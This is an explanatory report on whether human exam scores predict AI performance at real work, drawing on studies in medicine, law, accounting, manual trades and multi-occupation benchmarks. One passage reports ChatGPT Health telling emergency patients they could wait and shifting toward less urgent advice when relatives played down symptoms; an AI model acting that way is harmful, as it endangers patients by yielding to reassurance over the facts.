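In people, several things link knowledge to practical skill, but none of them has to exist in an AI system. Professional training usually teaches both. People with more general ability learn both faster, as the US military found when recruits with higher entrance scores also did better on hands-on tests. Conscientious students also tend to become conscientious employees.

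### A worked example

Suppose that in people

performance = 0.2 × knowledge + 0.4 × practical skill + chance

with everything in standard deviations from the average professional, and that knowledge and practical skill correlate at 0.5. The two weights are invented. The 0.5 is an assumption too, but it is close to the average correlation of 0.47 between written and hands-on scores in the military's project. To keep things simple, suppose also that the exam measures knowledge perfectly.

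Someone one standard deviation above average in knowledge will then be, on average, 0.5 above average in skill. Their expected performance is

0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40.

The exam therefore correlates with performance at 0.40, the same as the current estimate for job knowledge tests in hiring. Half of that correlation comes from skill, which the exam does not test.

Now take an AI system with knowledge of +3 and practical skill of −2. Anyone who applies the human correlation to its exam score will forecast

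0.40 × 3 = 1.2,

which is better than about 88% of professionals. Its expected performance is really

0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2,

which is better than only about 42%. Knowledge and skill contribute exactly as much to the system's work as they do to a person's. The forecast fails only because it assumes that so much knowledge comes with a good deal of skill.

Data on people don't show this, because very few people combine knowledge of +3 with a skill of −2 or lower. Among people with knowledge of +3, skill averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87. A skill of −2 is four standard deviations below that average, and only about one in 38,000 of these people would score that low or lower.

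The correlation also doesn't reveal how much knowledge contributes in its own right. Every row in this table gives a correlation of 0.40 in people:

| Weight on knowledge | Weight on practical skill | Expected performance of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.9 |

The exam forecast is right if only knowledge matters, but it is off by more than two standard deviations if skill matters most. Most follow-up studies of professional exams record only the score and the outcome, so we can't tell from them which row a profession is in.

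The forecast can also be too low. A system at +3 on both knowledge and skill would perform at 1.8, above the forecast of 1.2.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in their AI Snake Oil article on GPT-4, where they called human benchmarks "meaningless for bots". Besides raising the problem of contamination, they argued that even a language model that has never seen a particular exam question has seen many similar ones, so it can answer with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model can do the deeper reasoning professionals use at work. They expected such a model to have little to draw on when a lawyer asked about a new technology or a recent court decision.

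They also objected that professional exams, and the bar exam above all, put too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on practical skills, which are hard to test in a standardised way on a computer. Language models are best at knowledge, so in the terms of the worked example, the exams emphasise the quantity on which AI has its largest lead.

Later results have greatly weakened the argument about shallow reasoning. Claude Opus 5 scored 76 out of 100 on unpublished German cases that call for a full legal opinion, a task that is hard to do by matching a question to a similar one. In one of the article's own examples, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fooled ChatGPT by changing details of a business school question in a way that would not have fooled a person. That example was soon outdated. According to a comment under the article, GPT-4 got the altered question right every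 time.

The argument about content has held up better, because it doesn't depend on how well AI reasons. "Meaningless" is still too strong, since a high score on a new exam is good evidence of knowledge, which is useful at work. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it misguided to compare AI with professionals. They wanted researchers to measure how well AI does real professional tasks and to study professionals who use it in their jobs.

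### What measurement invariance requires

Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when its scores mean the same thing in two groups of people. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a mathematics test taken by native English speakers and by people still learning English. Two students who are equally good at mathematics should have the same chance of answering each question correctly. But if a question is wordy, the English learner's chance will be lower, and the score will partly measure English.

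Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the standard definition to AI. A test is invariant if

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the set of answers, ξ is the trait that the test should measure, g is the group, and F is the distribution of the answers. Once we know how much of the trait someone has, learning which group they belong to should not change our expectations about their answers. To check this, researchers usually fit a simple equation to each question:

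score on question i = αᵢ + λᵢ × trait + noise

Here αᵢ reflects how easy the question is, and λᵢ how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Researchers estimate both numbers separately in each group. If the estimates differ between groups by more than chance would explain, the groups' scores are not strictly comparable.

Sühr and colleagues compare giving an AI system a human test to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI.

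That conclusion is stronger than it needs to be for forecasting which tasks AI can do. A firm that wants to know whether an AI system can answer tax questions can test it on tax questions, whatever human trait those questions were meant to measure. The problem arises when the firm treats the score as a sign of something else, such as sound judgement with a difficult client.

Measurement invariance is also not enough to make a forecast work. In the worked example, the exam measured knowledge perfectly in both people and AI, so it was invariant, but the forecast was still 1.4 standard deviations too high. An exam-based forecast of performance works only if a given score means the same thing in both groups and goes with the same amount of practical skill.

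### Questions that are hard for people but not for AI

If an exam measures the same thing in people and in AI, the same questions should mostly be hard for both. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón tested this in October 2026 with Spain's exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They gave 839 questions to 12 AI configurations: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with two prompts. For 828 of the questions, they could compare the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did.

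The two measures of difficulty had a rank correlation of only 0.40, ranging from 0.30 in medicine to 0.49 in psychology.

A low correlation was partly inevitable. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so for four-fifths of the exam there were no differences in AI difficulty to compare. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón therefore ran a simulation to see how low the correlation would be if AI models were simply very good candidates:

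1. They took each question's difficulty from the human results.
2. They gave the simulated models the same advantage on every question, just large enough to match the real models' average score.
3. They generated answers 2,000 times and calculated the correlation each time.

The expected correlation was 0.63, with 95% of the results between 0.59 and 0.66. None of the 2,000 runs gave a correlation as low as the real one. The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that most candidates would get wrong and every configuration would get right, but the actual number was 147.

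So the models did not behave like strong human candidates with the same advantage on every question. One plausible reason is that a fact can be hard for people just because they rarely come across it. A pharmacy student may have read about an unusual side effect once, years ago, while a model may have trained on hundreds of texts that mention it.

The evidence from wrong answers is less clear. When a configuration made a mistake, it picked the candidates' most common wrong answer 63.7% of the time. If the configurations' mistakes had been spread over the wrong options in the same way as the candidates', the figure would have been 64.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This gives no support to the idea that AI makes very different mistakes from people on these exams. It doesn't show that they share the same misconceptions, though, because a plausible wrong answer can attract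 both for different reasons.

García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón did not formally test measurement invariance, because that requires each candidate's individual answers and they had only totals. They ran each configuration once, on a single year's exams, and did not check whether the models had trained on similar questions. Their simulation rules out a uniform advantage, but not every account in which people and AI share one scale of difficulty. The 12 configurations came from just two companies, and the correlation ranged from 0.31 for GPT alone to 0.39 for Claude alone.

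An earlier study, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found an even weaker relation. It used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students. The questions' difficulty for students and their difficulty for 21 AI models correlated at 0.13. But at least 90% of the models answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly, and Li and colleagues did not simulate how such high scores would affect the correlation, so the Spanish figure is the better guide. On mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39.

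Even among AI models, a question's difficulty can change when only the language changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, with the English original. After allowing for overall differences in score, 21% of the questions in Spanish and 69% in Swahili functioned differently from the English versions. Poor translations may explain some of this, but an AI system's score on an English exam may still be a weak guide to what it knows in Swahili, let alone to how it would work in that language.

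### Research on what AI tests measure

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 AI benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. The review found that 38.2% of the benchmarks took questions from human exams or other existing sources, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. It also found that 31.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, so most papers lacked even a rough check of whether scores carried over to such settings. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released outside conferences, so current practice may be better or worse.

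Tests designed for humans have sometimes failed badly when researchers checked whether they predict how AI models behave. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral views with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The two did not match, and in some cases the models that scored better behaved worse. These questionnaires record attitudes, and a model can easily give agreeable answers about itself. A correct answer to an exam question about drug doses is harder to fake, so the finding is only indirect evidence about professional exams.

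*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why a short exam works for people and may not work for AI. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. For example, someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake. Exam writers rely on this. A few questions are enough if no person who misunderstands the concept could answer them all correctly. The same questions work for an AI model only if it would misunderstand the concept in the same ways people do.

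To test the idea, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But models that had defined a concept correctly failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When asked to judge whether an example was genuine, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, while random guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

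The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The theory also depends on people being able to use any concept they can define, which is doubtful, because someone can know what a sonnet is and still struggle to write one. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about written exams, because an examiner who asked only for explanations would have given these models almost full marks.

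### Why exam scores may still be informative

AI systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with a common factor, a single number for each system that explains as much of the variation in scores as possible. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that such a factor explained 66% of the variation across AI tests, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), found that it explained 90% for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. If practical skills follow the same pattern, a system with a higher exam score should usually be better at the work too.

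Part of that factor is progress over time. Among children of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that any two AI tests will correlate if strong models do well on everything. Progress probably doesn't explain all of the factor, though. Krakauer found that, on a set of four tests, the common factor explained 92% of the variation even among eight models released within about a year (March 2023 to March 2024). It explained 64% among four models released since September 2024, when developers began to specialise some models in reasoning. With so few models in the later group, the fall is suggestive at best.

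Kearns (2025) also tried to split the common factor into parts, using much more data. His Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the results of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects model size. When he accounted for size and let scores rise along an S-shaped curve, three factors replaced it, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%.

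The evidence for that interpretation is thin. The thesis also reports a version with the S-shaped curve but without model size, and the split is almost identical, so the curve seems to have caused the split. Kearns's method predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than a rival method did, but the difference was not statistically significant. When he removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. AI systems seem to share a general ability that size doesn't fully explain, at least on multiple-choice reasoning tasks like these.

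However strong it is, a common factor among AI systems cannot tell us how they compare with people. Suppose that knowledge and skill go together perfectly in three AI systems, but that each has far more knowledge than skill by human standards. With the weights from the worked example, the results are:

| Knowledge | Practical skill | Forecast from the human correlation | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|---|
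| 2 | −3 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −2 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The exam ranks the three systems correctly but overrates all of them by more than a standard deviation. A researcher who measured the first two at work could calculate that, for AI, performance = 0.6 × knowledge − 2, and use this to predict the third system's performance exactly. Exam scores could therefore be quite useful for AI once researchers have calibrated them against measurements of AI at work, provided that exams and work tests rank the systems in much the same order.

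Much professional work also requires knowledge. A system with no information about a drug interaction cannot warn a patient about it, however well it communicates. In the hiring studies, more able people did better because they knew more about the job, and AI models that reproduced German statutes more accurately also wrote better legal opinions. When a colleague asks a tax adviser whether an expense is deductible, a correct written answer is nearly the whole task. The weights for that task may be close to the top row of the first table, where the exam forecast is right, while those for breaking bad news to a family are probably nearer the bottom.

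Finally, practical skill can change much faster in AI than in people. A surgeon or a barrister needs years of practice, and the resulting skill can't be copied to a colleague. An AI developer can have a model attempt similar tasks many thousands of times, reinforce the attempts that a grader accepts, and then run as many copies as it likes. If such training raised the system in the worked example from −2 to +2 on skill, its expected performance would rise from −0.2 to 1.4. That is above the 1.2 forecast from its exam score, even if the score stayed the same. This kind of training is easiest where a computer can check the result immediately, as with much programming, and harder where the result takes years to appear, as when a court has to decide whether a will is valid.

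## AI on practical exams and real cases, profession by profession

By late 2026, AI systems had outscored primary care doctors in simulated consultations, lawyers at legal research, and accountants at well-defined bookkeeping. They did less well when real patients had to supply the facts and act on the answer, and when accounting work took many connected steps and the final accounts had to be entirely correct. For manual work, a high score on the written exam is still almost no evidence that a machine can do the job.

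### Simulated medical consultations

The best models answer about 95% of US medical licensing questions correctly, but each question comes with the patient's story already written down. Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has to get the story by interviewing the patient. It also suggests diagnoses and plans treatment. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a video-call version in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*.

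Careful reasoning takes longer than a patient will wait for a reply, so AMIE splits the work among three programs that run at the same time. One talks to the patient and uses only the last five seconds of video to stay fast. Another maintains the list of possible diagnoses and decides what to ask or examine next. The third records signs such as a cough from the sound and pictures, so that AMIE can still use early signs late in the consultation. AMIE replies in 2.6 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for an earlier system whose programs ran one after another.

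The test was an OSCE in which fifteen actors played the same 100 cases for AMIE and for a group of ten qualified primary care doctors. Twenty other doctors graded the consultations, partly with a 20-point checklist for each case.

| Measure | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 98% | 90% (difference could be chance) |
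| Checklist: taking the history | 86% | 78% |
| Checklist: observing and examining | 74% | 47% |
| Checklist: planning treatment | 79% | 67% |
| Checklist: communication | 85% | 68% |
| Checklist: overall | 83% | 68% |

Many OSCEs have too few stations for a reliable score, but AMIE's lead across 100 cases is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of cases. Longer questioning doesn't explain the lead either, because consultations on both sides took roughly nine minutes.

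The comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors, though. Because AMIE has no face, the researchers had the doctors switch off their cameras. AMIE's biggest lead was in physical examination, where it told patients step by step how to move an arm or press on their own abdomen. The doctors mostly kept asking questions, perhaps because they are used to examining people in person. They would probably have done better with some practice at remote examinations.

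The two groups of judges also disagreed about AMIE's manner. The doctors who graded the consultations rated its empathy higher than the human doctors', at 82% against 71%. The actors, who took part in the conversations, saw no significant difference in empathy and favoured the human doctors on rapport, though that preference could be due to chance. This disagreement matters because communication was the only practical exam score that predicted complaints in the Canadian study of licensed doctors.

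AMIE also misses mistakes and clinical signs. When one actor moved the left knee instead of the right, AMIE did not correct it. In separate automated tests, it scored 3% on nystagmus (involuntary eye movements), 24% on tremor and 29% on mood and facial expression. AMIE cannot take account of a sign in its diagnosis if it does not detect it. The OSCE could include only signs that an actor can fake, and it left out children, skin conditions, hospital patients and intimate examinations.

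Google reports a similar result for treating a disease after diagnosis. In a blinded study with actors as patients, specialists compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors. Overall, AMIE reasoned about as well as the doctors, and its plans were more precise and closer to clinical guidelines. This version could look things up in hundreds of pages of clinical reference material during the consultation, which a doctor can hardly do with a patient in the room. For common conditions that an actor can portray, AI now does as well in simulated practice as on written exams.

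### Real patients in a clinic

Palepu and Schaekermann helped build AMIE, but they accept in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (2026) that even skilled actors playing patients cannot reproduce how complex and unpredictable real consultations are.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested an earlier, text-only version of AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient already had an urgent care appointment and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A doctor watched every chat over a shared screen, ready to stop it. The doctor handling the appointment then received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors who had not seen that list established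 the final diagnosis from the patient's records.

AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The final diagnosis was among the first three for 75% of patients and in first place for 56%. With so few patients, the margin of error on the 56% figure is about ten percentage points either way. The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

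Much of the fall from 91% with actors to 56% in the clinic probably has causes other than the difficulty of dealing with real people. The clinic version ran on older Gemini models, had no view of the patient, and had to suggest diagnoses before any blood tests or scans had been done. Actors' cases are also written with a correct answer, whereas many urgent complaints clear up before anyone finds out what they were. For 52 of the 98 patients, the "final diagnosis" was a doctor's judgement that no test had confirmed.

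That last point may also make AMIE look more accurate than it is. Most of the doctors who answered a survey had looked at AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment, so some of them may have adopted its suggestion. AMIE's suggestions did tend to match the final diagnosis more often when no test had confirmed it, although accuracy was still high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis was based on a test.

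Other doctors then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but the human doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The human doctors had more information, because they had met the patients and had AMIE's notes. A plan's practicality can depend on facts that never come up in a chat about symptoms, such as which tests the clinic can arrange this week.

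The patients were not typical either. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints, and accepted only patients who had a computer, spoke good English and had a single main complaint. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. A randomised trial comparing AI with standard care would provide much stronger evidence. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes such a trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, involving real patients in online appointments. It was still under way in August 2026.

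### When patients use AI on their own

In Boston, a doctor took over after AMIE finished, but many people ask a chatbot about their symptoms with no doctor involved. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well that works with 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024 (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*).

Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The Oxford researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

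| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model answers alone, with the full scenario | 95% |
| The model mentions the condition while talking to a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| The participant names the condition at the end | under 34.5% |

In about a quarter of the cases, the problem starts with what the participant tells the model. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out part of the story. More symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

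An even larger share goes wrong when the models pass their suggestions to participants. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were right. Participants then had to choose among them, and their final answers were hardly more accurate than the suggestions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without AI as for those using it.

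Even without a human user, the models were poor at judging how urgent a case was, choosing the right course of action in only 56% of cases on average. Participants who used the models chose correctly in at most 44% of cases, about the same as the comparison group.

This trial tests most directly whether exam scores predict practical performance, because Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 licensing exam questions about the same conditions. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how participants did. On several topics, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the answer. AI-simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard either. *Gold vs. Translation* cites a 2025 study by Alaa and colleagues for the broader finding that high benchmark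 scores do not predict real-world performance.

The models in the Oxford trial are now at least two generations old, so its percentages should not be applied to current systems. Newer systems may still have trouble judging urgency, however. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) summarises an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health told more than half of the patients who needed an emergency department that they could wait 24 to 48 hours. When family or friends played down the symptoms, the odds that its advice on borderline cases would change were about 12 times as high, and the change was mostly towards less urgent care. That estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6). Doctors often hear this kind of reassurance from relatives and have to discount it.

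The same paper cites a classic study by Hampton and colleagues of 80 new hospital outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis. Much of a doctor's diagnostic work is therefore taking the history.

AMIE's results in Boston suggest that a system designed to ask questions can get most of the information it needs from a real patient. That would solve the first problem in the Oxford trial. The Boston study did not test the second, which is whether someone alone at home can pick out the right suggestion and act on it. Its 90% figure measures how often AMIE's list included the right diagnosis, while the Oxford figure measures what people concluded for themselves.

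### Legal research

AI tools scored higher than lawyers in a legal research test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems (Fortune, 2025). Both wrote research reports, which were scored on accuracy, authoritativeness and appropriateness. The lawyers, who could use digital search tools, scored 69%, ChatGPT 74%, and three specialised legal tools between 76% and 78%.

ChatGPT scored 74% on the reports, while a recent version scored 93.5% on multiple-choice questions for the bar exam. But the lawyers, who had all passed a bar exam or something like it, scored only 69% on the reports. Full marks were harder for everyone to get on the reports than on the exam. Showing that AI is worse than people at a piece of work therefore requires a human score on the same assignment, not just a drop from AI's exam score.

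The result is also a year old, and current systems would probably do better. The specialised tools' small lead suggests that a general model already had most of the abilities these assignments required.

Research is the part of a lawyer's job most like an exam, since someone else has usually framed the question and the answer is a document. Longer documents are harder for AI. Most models scored low on the German legal opinions, for example, where later conclusions depend on earlier ones and an early mistake can undermine the rest.

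Interviewing clients and negotiating for them resemble the bar exam even less. Clients leave out facts that embarrass them or that they think don't matter, much as participants in the Oxford trial left out symptoms. For these tasks, the medical trials probably predict AI's performance better than its bar exam scores do.

### Accounting and the 37% figure

The report that AI now scores far above the average accountant's 37% or so comes from one small study, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026). Barton published it on 1 October for Mercor, a company that hires experts to build tests for AI. Twelve accountants each did four tasks from the month-end close, the monthly routine of checking and completing a company's books. They had to search the company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and hand in a table of results.

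The accountants' accuracy ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but dropped the plan because the models working alone left no room for improvement.

The 12 accountants, who averaged 37%, all held the American licence for certified public accountants (CPAs), so they had all passed the professional exam. They had about five and a half years' experience on average.

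The accountants' score of 37% understates how accurate they are at work. Mercor's experts originally wrote the tasks to defeat AI models and filled them with realistic traps, where overlooking one number could lose most of the marks. They expected junior accountants to score about 30% and mid-level ones 55%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and knew nothing about the company beforehand. Barton says the tasks happened to test what AI does best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and does not conclude that AI can replace accountants.

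The cost comparison needs similar care. Each criterion that the work met cost $10.35 with an accountant and $0.21 with Claude, a ratio of 49. Part of that comes from the accountants' low scores, because the cost of their time is spread over few successes. If they had met every criterion in the same time, each would have cost roughly

0.37 × $10.35 = $3.83,

which is still about 18 times as much as with Claude. Neither ratio includes the cost of having someone check the AI's work.

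In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four accounting exams, including the CPA exam. Its 2024 successor, GPT-4o, scored close to 0% on Mercor's tasks. OpenAI's o3 exceeded the accountants' average on those tasks in spring 2025, GPT-5 later reached about 69%, and several models now score at or near 100%. AI thus did well on the exams about two years before it could match licensed accountants on this work, so anyone who concluded from the 2023 exam scores that AI could already do such tasks was wrong at the time.

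### Where the accounts have to be entirely right

Mercor's study used simplified versions of tasks from a larger test, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026). TheT160 tasks in the full test are set in ten invented companies, each with its own accounting system and dozens of files, some of which contradict one another. A typical task requires seven or eight of these files and is graded on about 14 yes-or-no criteria. All the documents are new, so a model can't have memorised them.

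Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria, but very few answers were entirely right. Two later tests from September 2026 show higher scores but the same kind of gap between meeting many criteria and getting an answer entirely right. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) has AI systems complete the working papers for an audit, and *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tests accounting for crypto-assets.

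| Work | Partial credit | Tasks entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Month-end bookkeeping | 56% for the best model | At most 21.5% at least once in eight attempts, and 2.6% in all eight |
| Audit working papers | Over 85% for every model | Best model: 69% of attempts, and 44% of tasks in all eight |
| Crypto-asset accounting | 72% to 77% | At most 57% at least once in three attempts |

When models failed on crypto-assets, they routinely got the amount, the direction of the change and one side of the entry right, but put the other side in the wrong account. A student would get most of the marks for that answer, but an employer would have to find the mistake and redo the entry.

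The audit results also show that failure is not random. If Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 69% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only

0.69⁸ = 5%

of tasks. It actually did so on 44%, or 20 of the 45. There are evidently some audit tasks that it can do dependably and others that it usually gets wrong. That's good news for a firm that wants to use AI, because it can find out by testing which tasks are which. An average score for "auditing" would hide this, and so would a pass in an accounting exam.

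Benchek and colleagues reviewed low-scoring bookkeeping attempts by the three best models and attributed 59% to 79% of the failures to faulty reasoning. Only about a quarter came from failing to find information or follow instructions. Raising the budget from $1 to $50 per task helped only the models that had been running out of budget, and software designed for accounting added just 1.2 percentage points on average. Every model had its lowest score, or tied for it, on schedules and accruals, where it has to work out which costs and income belong to which month and carry the right balances forward. Benchek and colleagues attribute this to the number of steps and the judgement such tasks require. These tasks needed slightly fewer files than the others, so the amount of material doesn't explain the low scores.

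Mistakes also build up from one month to the next. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes a test in which a company, Penrose, had AI models keep a set of accounts. The models slowly became less accurate. One month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so an error in January is still there in December unless someone finds it. The models tested are now more than a year old, but errors still carry forward in the same way.

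Short bookkeeping tasks vary a lot in difficulty for AI. A tester quoted in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* says that a model can score 92% at picking the right account for a bank charge, but 30% to 40% at writing a journal entry of several lines with exact amounts. The first task resembles a multiple-choice question, since the model only has to choose from a list of accounts.

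### Manual and care trades

Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports the results of a 2022 OECD pilot study that rated written and practical exam tasks on the same scale. The study took 13 tasks from German and American exams for six occupations, including cosmetology, nursing, metalworking and office management. Twelve computer scientists rated how confident they were that existing technology could do each task, from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it"). The study did not run any AI system on the tasks.

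Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%. It was much higher for the dental assistants' tasks, which call for retrieving knowledge, than for tasks that need precise manual work. The two cosmetology tasks, a manicure and a perm, averaged 35% and 19%. Anyone who looked only at the written questions would have badly overestimated what a machine could do in these occupations.

At least seven of the 12 experts agreed on each of nine tasks, judging that AI could fully do four of them and could not yet do the other five. The experts were split on the remaining four, which included the manicure, a metalworking task and an office task. An average near 50% can therefore hide disagreement. One expert's average across all the tasks was 30% and another's was 73%.

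The reasons that the experts gave are more useful than the numbers:

- Hair is soft and moves when someone touches it, which makes it much harder for a robot to handle than a rigid part in a fixed position.
- A mistake on a metal part spoils the part, but a mistake on a person's head or body can injure someone.
- Factories are predictable and people's homes are not. Picking one object out of a cluttered space was still hard for robots.
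- In a task with many steps, small errors add up until the result is useless, even if the robot can do each step on its own.
- Some machines may be possible but would cost more than the worker they replace.

The ratings are rough. Experts tended to be more optimistic about tasks with short descriptions, possibly because a short description hides the difficulties. One task, for example, was to build a 3D computer model of an unspecified object. Two months later, the OECD asked the experts to rate AI on separate abilities, such as dexterity or understanding language, for nine of the tasks. The experts found the categories vague and the scale confusing, and the OECD decided to look for another approach.

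The study also took place in 2022, a few months before the launch of ChatGPT, and its ratings are far too low for the parts of these jobs that consist of talking and writing. The experts thought communicating with patients was among the hardest things for AI. Four years later, graders preferred AMIE's communication to that of qualified doctors, at least when actors played the patients.

There has been no comparable change for the physical parts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which compares AI with human experts across many kinds of task, concluded in July that humans still had a measurable advantage in physical action and in reliability over long periods of work. Robots' ability varies so much with the object and the surroundings that this general conclusion can't replace testing a particular robot on a perm or a weld.

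Another option is to change the task so that the machine needs less dexterity. Several of the OECD's experts thought this would often make more sense than building a robot that works like a person. AMIE has no hands, but it did better than doctors at remote physical examinations because the patients used their own hands. This works for someone with a sore knee, but a patient paralysed on one side by a stroke can't get from the bed to a wheelchair by following instructions, so somebody still has to lift them.

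## Work tests across many occupations

Researchers and AI companies have built work tests that span many occupations done at a computer. They give an AI system complete assignments, such as a financial report or a product design, and grade the results. The top scores have ranged from 2.5% to more than 75%, mostly because the tests contain different work and define success differently. Under the strictest standards, which require a result to be entirely right or acceptable to an employer without changes, even the leading systems fail more than half the assignments. There is much less evidence on whether AI systems with higher exam scores do better at this work.

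### How the grading changes the result

Test makers usually ask experienced workers for something they have really produced, along with the original request and the files that came with it. The AI system gets the request and the files, and the worker's own product serves as the standard. There are three common ways to grade the AI's version:

- **Blind comparison.** An expert sees the AI's product and the professional's without labels, and picks the better one or calls it a tie.
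- **Checklist with partial credit.** The grader counts how many requirements the product meets.
- **All-or-nothing.** The product counts only if everything is right, or if a client would accept it.

The choice of scoring method can affect the score more than the quality of the work does. Suppose an AI system writes ten reports, and each meets nine of its ten requirements. Its checklist score is 90%, but its all-or-nothing score is 0%. If the professionals' reports each met eight requirements and the experts judged only by the number of requirements met, the system would also win 100% of the blind comparisons.

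With all-or-nothing grading, a report with one wrong figure scores the same as a blank page, so a model can improve a lot before its score rises. Partial credit captures these improvements, but a model can earn most of it by meeting the easy requirements. Blind comparison shows how AI work compares with human work, but an expert may reject a usable report because the other one looks nicer.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

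Two tests from October 2025 gave very different impressions of what AI could do. OpenAI built one of them, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, which are the mostly digital ones with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts then made blind comparisons on 220 of the tasks, spending more than an hour on each.

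Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first. The experts judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI had little reason to favor a rival's model, so the ranking is credible.

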